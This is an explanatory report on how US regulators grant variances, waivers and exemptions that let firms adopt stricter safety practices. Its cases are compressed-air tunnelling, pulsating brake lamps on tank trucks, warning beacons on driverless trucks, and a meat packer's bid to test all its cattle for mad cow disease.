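# Changing or waiving rules so that firms can adopt stricter safety practices

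## Why rules forbid safer practices, and the legal ways to allow them

Safety regulation usually sets a minimum, which firms can exceed without permission. Occasionally, though, the law forbids a stricter practice, and a firm cannot legally adopt it until a regulator or legislature allows it. Any legal step that allows such a practice is an accommodation. Truck operators and messaging services have sought accommodations, and AI companies are now seeking them too.

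Tunnelling is one example. Crews who dig under rivers sometimes work in compressed air, which keeps the water out and steadies the soil. Their bodies take up nitrogen under pressure, and if they return to normal pressure too fast, the gas forms bubbles that can cripple or kill them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, sets the pace of the return in decompression tables. In *Outdated OSHA Standard Slowing Down Tunnel Work*, LHSFNA, a health and safety fund linked to the labourers' union, called the tables, by then already 40 years old, practically unusable. Breathing oxygen during decompression is now possible and less hazardous, but the tables make no allowance for it or for the higher pressures of modern work.

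A contractor who wants to use the better method therefore asks OSHA for a variance, which is permission under US workplace law for an employer to protect workers by its own method. OSHA has repeatedly granted such requests. It gave a variance to a Traylor joint venture for a single project, and a year later gave one to the contractor Traylor for future tunnels (OSHA, 2016). PolicyRisk's *OSHA Grants Variance for Potomac River Tunnel's Compressed Air Operations* summarises another, which took effect on 29 December 2025. It lets one project's builders use French decompression tables from 1992, with oxygen, which can shorten decompression by about a third.

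### Where the conflict comes from

The decompression tables are a prescriptive rule because they specify the method, in this case how many minutes to spend at each pressure. A performance rule would specify the result and let the employer choose the method. Prescriptive rules are easy to check, but they block better methods developed after the rules were written. Performance rules rarely cause this problem. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency doesn't grant variances from performance rules because they don't require a particular method from which an employer would need a variance.

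Other conflicts arise where the rule is up to date but protects something other than safety. Privacy law restricts the reading of private messages, including to search for child abuse material. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, which can include agreements to be more careful. Under US drug law, a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name original, which helps keep the two interchangeable, so a generic manufacturer that learns of a new danger cannot add a warning on its own. New technology will not resolve these conflicts, because somebody has to decide how much privacy, competition or uniformity to give up for how much safety.

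A third conflict arises when a ban on dangerous conduct also covers people who test for the danger. Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful output. If the output is an image that is a crime to create, a successful test may itself be a crime, whatever the tester's motive. Legislators cannot simply loosen the ban, because offenders would then claim to be testers.

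### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | Who grants it | Time needed | Whom it binds | Who can still sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement discretion | The agency, sometimes a single inspector | No set procedure | Nobody; the agency can change its mind | Private plaintiffs and other governments, wherever the law already lets them |
| Guidance or comfort letter | The agency | No set procedure | The agency, loosely; courts may read the rule differently | The same people |
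| Exemption or variance | The agency, if a statute gives it the power | Roughly six months to two years | The agency and the named firm or class, on conditions | Opponents of the grant; injured people, in many cases; other governments, unless a statute stops them |
| Amended regulation | The agency, after public comment | Often years | Everyone under the rule | Opponents of the new rule; injured people, sometimes more easily than before |
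| Statutory defence or derogation | The legislature | Often years | Courts, prosecutors and agencies | Only those whom the statute leaves free to sue |

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's choice not to pursue a breach, and OSHA has a written policy on it. Its inspectors treat some departures from a standard as "de minimis", or too slight to penalise. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* gives the example of a ladder with rungs 13 inches apart where the standard allows 12. The same category covers employers whose protections are state of the art, go beyond the standard and work at least as well. It also covers employers who follow a proposed rule or a newer consensus standard (one agreed by experts or an industry body), if workers are at least as safe. OSHA (1989) told employers this when they asked about proposed standards delayed in a long rulemaking.

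The attraction is that the employer doesn't have to apply. But the inspector judges the method after the employer has committed to it, which is probably why tunnel contractors still apply for variances when some of them might fit the state-of-the-art category. Courts rarely interfere with a decision not to enforce. *Waivers, Exemptions, and Prosecutorial Discretion* (Nielson, 2017) traces this to *Heckler v. Chaney*, the 1985 Supreme Court decision that left agencies to judge how best to use their resources. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014) says courts start from the same case when an agency announces a period of non-enforcement. An outsider will therefore struggle to make the agency enforce the rule. But where the law lets that outsider sue the firm directly, the firm can't use the agency's decision not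 to enforce as a defence.

Guidance works best when a firm wrongly believes that a rule forbids a safer practice. Without any change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has told makers of medical devices that they can always update a device for cybersecurity, and that it does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose. In a comfort letter, an agency tells a single firm that it reads the rule as allowing the practice, or that it sees no reason to act. OSHA rejects variance applications as unnecessary where an earlier letter of interpretation already permits the method. It is less clear how far a firm can rely on guidance. The OSHA page that explains this policy carries a notice that its contents are not final agency action and may change.

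Waivers and exemptions are regulators' decisions that a rule does not bind a named firm or class, usually for a fixed time and on conditions. The U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Transportation to grant both from truck safety rules. A waiver lasts at most three months, is meant for "unique events", and needs no public comment. An exemption lasts up to five years and is renewable. To get an exemption, the applicant must supply a safety analysis and name its countermeasures. The government must publish the request, take comments and decide within 180 days. It must revoke the exemption at once if safety falls or the firm breaks the conditions. While a waiver or exemption is in effect, no state may enforce a conflicting law against the firm. This section of the Code contains nothing explicit about damages claims by injured motorists.

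Workplace variances are narrower, covering only the named employer or class of employers at the named workplaces. OSHA takes about a year to grant one, but it can issue an interim order in the meantime. An employer whose sites are all in one of the 27 states and territories that run their own workplace safety programmes must apply there instead.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, gives the fullest general advice on these powers in Recommendation 2017-7, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). ACUS urged agencies to consider letting firms apply for relief by showing that their conduct will achieve the same purpose as full compliance. It also advised agencies to treat similar applicants alike, announce how long the relief lasts, consider inviting public comment, and explain their decisions in writing. Under the recommendation,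 an agency that grants many similar waivers should consider rewriting the rule. ACUS recommendations are not binding, and OSHA, which spent a decade granting tunnel variances from the same old tables, seems to have done what ACUS warned against.

ACUS's definitions of "waiver" and "exemption" are less useful. It uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly given an agency power to excuse someone from a rule, and "exemption" where that power is only implied. Mallon, commenting on the draft, objected that Congress often expressly grants power to issue exemptions too. The trucking statute, for example, expressly grants both powers, which differ mainly in length and procedure. Outside a particular statute, the two words are best treated as interchangeable.

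Amending the regulation removes the conflict for every firm at once, if the agency completes the amendment. In November 2013 the FDA proposed to let generic drug makers strengthen their warnings before it had reviewed the change, as brand-name makers already could. FDA (2018) withdrew the proposal five years later, for a reason that affects how far to trust a firm's complaint that the law will not let it be safer. In 2011 the Supreme Court had held that patients could not sue generic makers under state law for inadequate warnings, because federal rules stopped those makers from changing the label (Justia's summary of *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing*, 2011). The new rule would have ended that protection, as JD Supra noted. Two senior FDA officials said manufacturers had feared "significant new burdens and liabilities", in a statement reported in KFF Health News' *Generic Drugmakers Get Year-End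 Gift As FDA Backs Off Product-Liability Rule Proposal*. The industry preferred to remain barred from strengthening its warnings rather than become liable for inadequate ones.

An amendment can also permit a precaution without requiring it. In October 2026 the US road safety regulator proposed standard specifications for cyan lamps that show other road users a vehicle is driving itself. The lamps would be optional for manufacturers, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

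The highest level of permission comes from the legislature, which can write a defence into a criminal statute or create a safe harbour, which shields conduct from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. In the EU, a legislated exception to a general rule is called a derogation. Such provisions often carry a sunset clause, which ends the permission on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Where the obstacle is criminal or competition law, permission from a lower level may offer little protection, because a safety regulator's letter does not bind a prosecutor or a private plaintiff.

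### The equivalence test

Most exemption powers depend on an equivalence test, which requires the substitute practice to be at least as safe as following the rule. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking in the US, applied this test to warning lights on driverless trucks. US rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway shoulder to set out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. The developers Waymo and Aurora asked the FMCSA to accept flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead.

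Waymo and Aurora each submitted a study to support the request. Waymo's tested 48 drivers on a Virginia test track. Aurora's recorded over 7,000 vehicles passing a stopped truck on one stretch of a Texas interstate, and found that similar proportions of motorists reacted to beacons and to triangles, at similar distances. FMCSA refused the request in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) because the companies had described the device loosely, offered no adequate monitoring, and provided too little data to justify permission for the whole industry nationwide. The agency had published the application in March 2023 and decided in December 2024, far beyond the statute's 180-day limit.

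Aurora sued, then dropped the case when the agency gave it a short waiver in 2025. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) let it use the beacons, subject to conditions, from October of that year, and the agency then issued further three-month waivers. The last, FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), was issued in July 2026 and ran until 9 October. A year of consecutive waivers is hard to reconcile with a power meant for unique events, but it did get around a real difficulty, since the rule prevents applicants from collecting the road data they need. Congress has also allowed pilot programmes of up to three years to address this difficulty, and OSHA has experimental variances for the same purpose.

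In October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los triángulos de advertencia* (2026) reports that the agency's evidence included research in which motorists braked or changed lane further from the truck when they saw beacons. It also included Aurora's record under the waivers: 34 trucks, more than 500,000 miles, and no crash or malfunction with the beacons lit. But the beacons had been lit for less than ten hours in total, so this record is weak evidence and the finding depends on the studies of drivers' reactions. The exemption is stricter than the old rule in one respect, because the beacons must start within five minutes. Operators must report relevant crashes within five days, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), and other companies may join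 by notifying the agency.

A regulator's decision depends heavily on what it compares. Objectors asked how the beacons would work if a truck were lying on its side. The agency replied that triangles also fall over, and that drivers misplace them or never set them out. It had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often. Comparing beacons with triangles as drivers actually use them seems right. But the agency held missing data against the applicants in 2024 and against the objectors in 2026.

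The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association called the exemption a "corporate carve-out", according to *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* in its magazine, Land Line. The charge is that this was ordinary deregulation, in which a firm asks to do less. OSHA refuses any variance application that offers no alternative protection, and the beacons would meet that requirement. But Aurora wanted to use beacons so that it could run trucks without drivers. Supporters of the first application had argued that beacons would spare drivers a dangerous walk along the roadside, yet the exemption leaves every truck with a human driver under the old rule. A firm that offers equal safety at lower cost also passes an equivalence test, so passing does not show that the firm wanted to be safer.

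In September 2026 Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by van in Texas and Oklahoma, challenged the agency's waivers in a federal appeals court, arguing that they exposed him to a roadside hazard. The agency answered that his fear was too speculative to give him standing. The court declined to suspend the waiver while the case went on.

### Permission before the practice, and permission after it

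Waymo and Aurora applied for anticipatory accommodation, which is permission given before a firm starts the practice. After-the-fact accommodation is given once the firm has already started the practice in breach of the rule. It may cover only future conduct or also forgive the earlier breach, and a firm that wrongly assumes it does both can still be punished for the earlier breach. ACUS limited its advice to relief granted in advance, so it did not cover an agency's decision to leave a past breach unpunished.

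OSHA's *Effect of variances* gives every variance "only future effect" and lets the agency decline to consider an application on an issue for which the employer is already contesting a citation. Suppose a tunnel contractor starts using oxygen decompression in January and obtains a variance in December. The contractor is within the law from December, but for the earlier months it depends on the agency choosing not to enforce the rule, even though the method was the same and the agency has now accepted that it protects workers at least as well. Groendyke Transport, an American tank-truck operator, took a similar risk when it fitted its trailers with pulsating brake lamps and asked for permission afterwards.

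## Pulsating brake lamps on tank trucks

Groendyke hauls fuel and other hazardous liquids from Enid, Oklahoma, and motorists kept driving into the back of its trailers. Federal rules require its drivers to stop or slow sharply at railway crossings, which the motorist behind may not expect. In *How a Tanker Fleet is Using Unorthodox Trailer Lighting* (Park, 2020), Brian Gigoux, the firm's vice president of equipment and maintenance, said that in some of the crashes the car left no skid marks, and that after some fatal ones a mobile phone was found on the car's floor.

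Groendyke could train only its own drivers, so it looked for a way to get other drivers' attention. In 2014 its staff began testing lamps at the Enid terminal. Aircraft lamps were too bright, so the staff chose an off-the-shelf amber strobe and mounted it about nine feet up, where a driver could see it over a tall pickup. It flashes about 73 times a minute while the truck brakes and costs about $150 to buy and install, according to FleetOwner's *Blinking lights cut tanker truck crashes by nearly 34%* (2020). The ordinary red brake lamps still come on.

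The strobe was illegal because a federal trucking regulation, 49 CFR 393.25(e), requires all exterior lamps on commercial trucks, including optional ones, to burn steadily. There are exceptions for turn signals, hazard lamps, and warning lamps on school buses, tow trucks, oversized loads and some emergency and service vehicles, but not for brake lamps on fuel tankers. Groendyke's suppliers would not build a non-compliant trailer, so the firm ordered trailers with a lawful third brake lamp and replaced the red unit with the strobe.

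The firm began converting its fleet in the second quarter of 2015, without authorisation, and had converted 632 of its 1,440 trailers by 31 July 2017. Gigoux told Park that the firm received 40 to 50 violations, all in two states and most of them in one, where a weigh station stood on a busy route. Inspectors there said they would write a ticket every time a converted trailer came through. Enforcement was light, at fewer than one ticket per million miles, but Gigoux told FleetOwner that the tickets drove the firm to seek an exemption.

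### From application to expiry

Groendyke petitioned FMCSA in April 2018 under the truck exemption statute, 49 U.S.C. 31315, and its procedure in 49 CFR Part 381. To show equivalent safety, it cited its own crash record and government research on flashing signals. It also argued that if tow trucks could use flashing lights, carriers of hazardous loads should be able to as well.

FMCSA published the request in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 30 July 2018 and accepted comments until 29 August. The notice states that Groendyke had fitted the lamps without permission.

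The agency received 34 comments. Three trade associations and 21 individuals supported the application. Ten individuals opposed it, saying that the lamp might distract motorists or that an amber brake lamp might confuse people used to red ones. (Gigoux later told Park that there had been no negative comments.) The Truckload Carriers Association pointed out that motorists would still see the steady red lamps. It also disclosed that several of its members had, like Groendyke, used pulsating lamps. National Tank Truck Carriers wanted the agency to extend the permission to every tank trailer and then write it into the rules.

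In April 2019 FMCSA decided that the exemption "would likely achieve" at least as much safety as the existing rule, as the statute requires. It acknowledged the worry about confusion but called the firm's 33.7% reduction in rear-end crashes "both persuasive and compelling". The decision came about a year after the application, roughly twice the 180 days the statute allows.

The exemption ran for five years from 26 April 2019. It applied only to Groendyke's trailers and allowed only an amber lamp at the upper centre of the rear, in addition to the red lamps. The agency had to revoke the exemption if safety declined, but it did not require crash reports. It asked anyone with evidence of harm to contact it, which is a weak way to find out whether lamps on another company's trailers are causing crashes.

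While the exemption lasted, it overrode conflicting state law for Groendyke's interstate operations, so states could not ticket those trucks for the lamps. States could choose whether to adopt the same exemption for trips within their borders. The grant does not mention the earlier tickets, and Park was left hoping that the agency would remove them from the firm's record.

The exemption expired on 26 April 2024, before FMCSA had acted on the renewal. In late June the agency renewed it for six months, backdated to April. That extension ran out on 26 October, and on 20 November, having received no comments, FMCSA published a full renewal, also backdated, which lasts until April 2029. Groendyke therefore ran its lamps without published permission for two months and then for more than three weeks, though the backdating covered both gaps. FMCSA never gave retrospective cover for the four years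 before the first exemption. The renewal also required a yearly report on crashes, mileage and any sign of malfunction or confusion, which the original exemption had not.

### Testing the 33.7%

Groendyke compared crash rates per mile for trailers with and without the strobe from January 2015 to July 2017. FMCSA published the percentage difference but not the number of crashes in either group, so readers can't tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

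Gigoux told FleetOwner that trailers without strobes covered 36.47 million miles and trailers with them almost 55 million. If both groups had the same number of crashes, the crash rate per mile for the strobe trailers would be 36.47 ÷ 55, or 0.663, of the rate for the others. That is a fall of 33.7%, which matches the published figure. So the two groups probably had equal or nearly equal numbers of crashes, and the strobe trailers covered more miles. The agency's statement that they were in 33.7% "fewer" collisions would then be true only per mile.

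The example below uses Groendyke's mileages with invented crash counts and assumes that crashes happen independently. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. The standard approximation is to divide the ratio of the two rates, 0.663, by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) for the lower limit and multiply it by the same factor for the upper limit, where a and b are the numbers of crashes in the two groups.

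| Crashes in each group (invented) | Observed change per mile | 95% interval for the true change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 33.7% fewer | 72% fewer to 59% more |
| 25 | 33.7% fewer | 62% fewer to 15% more |
| 50 | 33.7% fewer | 55% fewer to 2% fewer |
| 200 | 33.7% fewer | 45% fewer to 19% fewer |

If both groups had the same number of crashes, each would need about 46 for the interval to rule out the possibility that the strobes had no effect. A car would then have hit a trailer without strobes about once every 800,000 miles. Groendyke may have had that many crashes, since a fleet's records can include minor bumps. The agency could have settled the matter by publishing the number of crashes in each group.

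The comparison would have other weaknesses even with more crashes. Groendyke chose which trailers got the strobe, and neither notice describes random selection. Road tests began with a few trailers at Enid and spread to Kansas City, Fort Worth and Denver, so the strobes may have been concentrated on particular routes. The data also start in January 2015, but conversion started in the second quarter. All of the first winter's miles therefore count as miles without the strobe, and a growing share of later miles count as miles with it. Other changes over those 31 months, such as in routes or weather, could be mistaken for an effect of the strobe.

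The mileages raise a further doubt. If all 632 converted trailers had carried strobes from the first day, they would have averaged about 87,000 miles each, against 45,000 for the remaining 808. The firm converted them gradually, so the real gap must be wider, unless its figures leave out some of the trailers without strobes. The busiest trailers seem to have got the lamps. These probably do more long motorway runs and fewer short urban deliveries, so they stop less often per mile and give motorists fewer chances to run into them. That alone could produce a sizeable difference in the crash rate.

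The claim about railway crossings is even weaker. Groendyke reported that trailers with the strobe had no rear-end crashes at crossings, and the trade press wrote that the lamps had eliminated such crashes. But the firm never gave the figure for trailers without strobes, as FMCSA noted in 2024, five years after it first granted the exemption.

Groendyke's renewal application did not fill these gaps. The firm reported that rear-end crashes had fallen notably since 2018, while the share of its trailers with the lamp rose from 38% to 93%. By the end, it had almost no trailers without the lamp to use for comparison, and the period includes the pandemic, when traffic changed everywhere. The 38% figure is also odd, because 632 of the firm's 1,440 trailers (44%) already had the lamp in mid-2017.

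The agencies' research gives the lamp some independent support. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards for new vehicles, had found that flashing all the rear lamps together, more brightly, got distracted drivers to look back at the road. FMCSA had developed a panel of 12 lights that flashed five times a second when a vehicle was closing in dangerously from behind. The panel performed well on a test track and on public roads, but the agency dropped plans for a full field trial because of the cost and doubts that fleets would pay. Another NHTSA study found that amber turn signals reduced certain rear impacts by 5.3% compared with red ones.

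None of these studies tested Groendyke's lamp, which flashes whenever the driver brakes, whether or not another vehicle is about to hit the truck. They also suggest smaller benefits than Groendyke reported. The American Trucking Associations told the agency that NHTSA's research on cars had found crash reductions of up to 5.1% from signals that included flashing. It took Groendyke's result as a sign that the lamps work even better on trucks. But that result is more than six times the earlier estimate and comes from a comparison with many flaws, so it is more likely to be an overestimate.

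Still, the agency was probably right to grant the exemption. Groendyke had to show only that an extra lamp was unlikely to make things worse, and the existing research, the red lamps that stayed on the trucks and millions of miles without obvious trouble supported that. It did not have to prove any reduction in crashes. The 33.7% figure deserves much less weight as a measure of how many crashes the lamp prevents, which is how the industry has used it ever since.

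### How the exemption spread

In October 2020, at the request of National Tank Truck Carriers, the agency let every operator of tank trailers add a red or amber pulsating lamp, as Lockridge (2020) reported in *Tank Truck Carriers May Add Extra Pulsating Rear Brake Lamp to Trailers*. Two months later the lamp maker Grote Industries obtained an exemption for any carrier that fitted its lamp to a trailer or van-body truck. Grote had cited Groendyke's exemption and the fleet's experience in its application (FMCSA, 2020). Both applicants asked permission first, but they could support their requests with data that Groendyke had collected by breaking the rule.

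A Grote sales director later told FleetOwner that Groendyke had compared about 500 trailers with the lamps to 500 without them over three years, but the agency's notices describe no such design. Supporters were still citing the 33.7% figure in 2026, when another lamp maker received an exemption like Grote's, according to Truck News' *FMCSA approves Truck-Lite pulsating brake light exemption for commercial vehicles* (2026).

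Intellistop also asked first but fared much worse. Its module pulses a truck's existing required red brake lamps four times in under two seconds whenever the driver brakes, then lets them burn steadily. Potential customers feared that this would break the steady-burning rule, so Intellistop applied on behalf of all motor carriers. By September 2022 it had waited more than 560 days and asked a court to order a decision, according to FleetOwner's *Intellistop goes to court for FMCSA ruling on its brake lamps* (2022). The agency refused the application in October.

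In *Intellistop Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal. The agency mainly argued that earlier exemptions had added a lamp, whereas Intellistop wanted to alter lamps that the law requires. Intellistop had no data to show that the brake lamps would still work if its module failed. It also could not show how motorists would react to large numbers of trucks with pulsing lamps, which could soon be on the road because the module takes five minutes to install. The judges found that the agency had been wrong to state that no earlier research covered pulsing lamps in place of steady ones, but they upheld the decision because the other gaps in the data were enough to support it.

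In Bulk Transporter's *Court upholds FMCSA's denial of Intellistop's exemption request*, Luke Loy, a retired FMCSA engineer who was listed as the contact on Groendyke's notices, called the ruling disappointing.

The agency had offered to consider carriers individually, and by April 2026 it had exempted eight that wanted the module, according to Land Line's *Should FMCSA grant Intellistop's industry-wide exemption?* (2026). One of them, Meiborg Brothers, relied on published studies of flashing brake lights (FMCSA, 2024), much the same kind of evidence as Intellistop had offered. Individual exemptions limit how many pulsing trucks are on the road, but they don't reduce the risk on each truck, because a failed module is as dangerous on Meiborg's trucks as on any other carrier's. FMCSA rejected Polytech Plastic Molding's application for the same module in December 2024.

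These decisions have become routine, as Yarde Metals' application for an extra amber lamp like Groendyke's shows. FMCSA published the application in April 2025 and granted a five-year exemption on 28 April 2026. There were only two commenters, and both opposed the application. One of them, AWM Associates, argued that Yarde needed no exemption because no law requires the lamp. FMCSA replied that the steady-burning rule covers additional lamps as well as required ones.

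The agency's reasoning had changed since 2019. Groendyke's crash figures do not appear in the Yarde decision. The agency relied on its older research and on the absence of evidence that lamps under earlier exemptions had compromised safety. It also described that research more cautiously. In 2019 it had written of "substantial performance gains" from brighter flashing lamps, and now it wrote that people had rated flashing lamps as attention-getting. Yarde's lamp sits at the frame rail, near the bottom of the vehicle. Groendyke had deliberately put its lamp nine feet up, and Park had thought that a low position would probably make the lamp less effective. The agency did not discuss the difference in height. It required yearly crash reports from Yarde, the first due in April 2027.

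By October 2026, 13 motor carriers held exemptions from the rule, according to Land Line's *Another motor carrier seeks exemption from steady-burning light rule*. Many more firms have permission, because the tank-trailer and lamp-maker exemptions cover whole classes of carrier, but firms keep applying for their own. Metronet asked that autumn to use Grote's lamp and told the agency that rear-end crashes made up 19% of its reportable crashes in 2025, according to Land Line's *Exemption season?* (2026). Liberty Bulk Transport already pulses its third brake lamp under the tank-trailer exemption, but applied for its own exemption as further protection against citations, according to Bulk Transporter's *Safety tech and streamlined rules* (2026).

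### Why there is still no rule

In 2018, the tank truck association asked for a change to the rule. AWM Associates, which dislikes exemptions, also asked for one when Grote sought renewal in 2025. The Administrative Conference recommends that an agency consider changing a rule once it has granted many similar waivers. FMCSA has renewed the exemptions instead.

One reason is that FMCSA controls only part of the relevant law. NHTSA's Standard 108 requires steady brake lamps on new vehicles, and FMCSA cannot change it. Another statute forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that meets a NHTSA standard. It does not cover motor carriers, so exempting individual carriers causes less conflict between the agencies than a general rule would. FMCSA gave a similar reason for preferring individual applications when it refused Intellistop's request.

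The agency can amend its own rules when the change does not conflict with NHTSA's standards. In February 2026 it stopped requiring a legible certification label on the bars that keep cars from sliding under trailers, because carriers were getting citations for worn labels on sound equipment. It said the change did not affect NHTSA's standard, Bulk Transporter reported.

A rule would also need better evidence than an exemption. Gigoux told Park that the firm had avoided a constantly flashing light because people stop noticing it after a couple of minutes. Groendyke's lamp may work partly because it is rare, and if every truck had one, motorists might get used to it. No single fleet can test this. Relevant experience may already exist, since commenters told the agency that 37 states allow brake lamps to flash. Intellistop's president, Michelle Hanby, says in Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA grants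 more pulsating brake lamp exemptions* that the agency did not dispute this.

Exemptions could supply the missing data if FMCSA attached the right conditions, but its reporting requirements are uneven. Groendyke must now report its crashes and mileage every year. Grote's exemption is open to any carrier that fits the lamp to a trailer or van-body truck, yet FMCSA requires only an annual list of the carriers using it. In comments supporting the renewal, Amazon and the haulier Schneider National said their rear-end collisions had fallen significantly. Satisfied customers are the most likely to comment, so the agency should have asked every user for crash counts.

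The exemptions may also have weakened the demand for a rule. The fleets that care most about the lamp can already use it, and a manufacturer with its own exemption has an advantage over one without. Intellistop, which has no exemption of its own, has the strongest reason to want a general change.

A 2025 bill in Congress would have treated Standard 108 as already allowing high-mounted stop lamps that pulse briefly, and would have given regulators 180 days to write performance-based standards for them. The 2026 surface transportation bill would instead set up a committee to examine whether pulsating lights reduce crashes, deaths and injuries.

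That is a harder test than the one for exemptions, which requires only that the lamp be at least as safe. A lamp could therefore qualify for every available exemption and still fall short of what a rule would need. Representative Daniel Webster tried to replace the harder test with the easier one. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Webster of Florida* (Webster, 2026) also proposed that the committee consider data from exempt carriers, and that the government take no enforcement action under Standard 108 against qualifying lamps in the meantime. A House committee voted the amendment down. Representative Rick Larsen argued that it would weaken the standard, and that NHTSA's experts, not Congress, should decide what complies, according to CCJ's *House says 'no' to blanket pulsating brake light provision*.

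### The same test for driverless trucks

The warning beacons on driverless trucks came under the same statute and partly under the same rule, because they flash and so also needed relief from the steady-burning requirement. FMCSA refused Waymo and Aurora in December 2024, objecting, as it had with Intellistop, that a broad exemption lacked the "necessary monitoring controls to ensure highway safety". Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) reported that Aurora received its first waiver on 9 October 2025, during a government shutdown.

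Groendyke and Aurora gave FMCSA very different evidence. Groendyke counted crashes over about 55 million miles of driving with its lamps, in an unsupervised trial. Aurora collected its road data under a waiver, with FMCSA supervising. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026), which set the terms of the January waiver, required the truck's ordinary hazard lights to flash for the whole stop and required carriers to answer the agency's questions about their data. But Aurora's beacons were lit for only a few hours, far too little time to measure an effect on crashes.

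Aurora also had more to prove than Groendyke, because its beacons replace the triangles, while Groendyke's strobe left the required brake lamps unchanged. The beacons are fixed to the cab, so they can't be placed back along the road before a bend, as triangles can. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association warned in 2023 that beacons would not work when a truck stopped within 500 feet of a curve, and that Aurora had described no backup if they failed, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026).

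The agency nevertheless let every qualifying driverless operator use the beacons, which is hard to reconcile with its treatment of Intellistop. In April 2026 Intellistop asked again for an industry-wide exemption and offered to accept the same reporting terms as Grote. By late October the agency had received 34 comments and announced no decision, according to Land Line. The agency can no longer object simply that the device changes required safety equipment across a whole industry. It can still object to the scale of the request, because any carrier in the country could fit Intellistop's module in minutes, whereas Aurora had 109 trucks when it applied and hoped for 200 by the end of the year.

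## The meat packer refused permission to test all its cattle

Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, a meat packer in Arkansas City, Kansas, wanted to test for mad cow disease in every animal it slaughtered. Groendyke could fit its lamps before asking permission because anyone can buy a strobe, but Creekstone needed permission first because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) controlled who could buy the test kits.

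Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is always fatal. Abnormal proteins called prions build up in the animal's brain and destroy it. Cattle catch the disease from feed that contains the remains of infected animals. People who eat contaminated beef can develop a similar illness. By the time of the case, it had killed about 190 people, nearly all of them in Britain.

The first American case of mad cow disease came to light on 23 December 2003, in a cow in Washington State. Fifty-eight export markets then closed to American beef, according to Creekstone Farms' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2006). US beef exports fell by 75%, according to the first of two court rulings on the dispute, *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (Robertson, 2007). Creekstone said the bans in Japan and South Korea cost it $200,000 a day in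 revenue.

Japan tested its own cattle at slaughter, whatever their age, and Creekstone decided to do the same with the 300,000 or so it processed each year. According to Dow Jones' *DJ Creekstone Farms Premium Beef Counters USDA BSE Claims* (2006), it was prepared to spend $6 million a year, or about $20 an animal. It built a laboratory at its plant and sent staff to France to train with Bio-Rad, whose rapid test gives a result in about eight hours. But Bio-Rad could not sell it the kits without USDA's permission, which Creekstone requested on 19 February 2004.

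### The refusal

A week later a senior USDA vet told a reporter that Creekstone could face prosecution if it tested without approval. A spokesman then said the offender would be any company that sold Creekstone the kits. On 17 March USDA restricted the sale and use of all BSE kits to laboratories that state and federal officials had approved. Bio-Rad's import permit carried the same restriction. The district court dates the permit to 4 March 2004 and the appeals court to 4 March 2005. USDA rejected Creekstone's request at a meeting on 8 April and repeated the refusal in a letter on 1 June.

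Kansas State University already tested cattle for USDA. At a USDA official's suggestion, it asked to make Creekstone's laboratory a satellite of the university's own. USDA refused that request too, on 5 August, because it considered BSE testing "an inherently governmental function".

Creekstone had no set procedure for seeking an exemption, as truck operators do. Viña (2006), in *The Private Testing of Mad Cow Disease*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, could not establish which licence a private company would need. Creekstone's managers said they had asked USDA the same question, and that the department had rejected the idea without answering the question. In May 2006 a House committee voted down an amendment that would have let packers test their own cattle.

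### Whether a test on a dead animal is "treatment"

Creekstone sued on 23 March 2006. USDA claimed authority over the test kits under the Virus-Serum-Toxin Act of 1913, which Congress passed after farmers had bought useless serum against hog cholera. The Act forbids the sale of any "worthless, contaminated, dangerous, or harmful" virus, serum, toxin or "analogous product" intended for the treatment of domestic animals. It also requires importers of such products to have a permit.

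The Act has no explicit provision on diagnostic tests or on restricting who uses a product, but USDA had addressed both by regulation. It defined "treatment" as the "prevention, diagnosis, management, or cure" of animal disease, and since 1976 it had claimed the power to restrict a product's use where public health, interest or safety required it.

Creekstone argued that these regulations went beyond the Act and that, even if they were valid, they could not cover a test on brain tissue from a dead animal with an incurable disease. It also claimed that even if USDA had the power to refuse, the refusal was arbitrary, meaning that it had no rational basis.

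On 29 March 2007 Judge James Robertson upheld the regulations but ruled for Creekstone on the kits. He reasoned that the kits were not a treatment, because BSE has no cure and the kits work only on dead cattle. USDA had written in 2005, when it declined to require tests on Japanese beef, that testing at slaughter was not meaningful for human or animal health. Robertson also objected that the department could not "have it both ways" by calling the kits worthless for healthy young cattle while claiming authority to regulate them as treatment. AP's *Judge Rules U.S. Government Must Allow Private Testing for Mad Cow Disease* (2007) reported that he put the order on hold, and USDA appealed.

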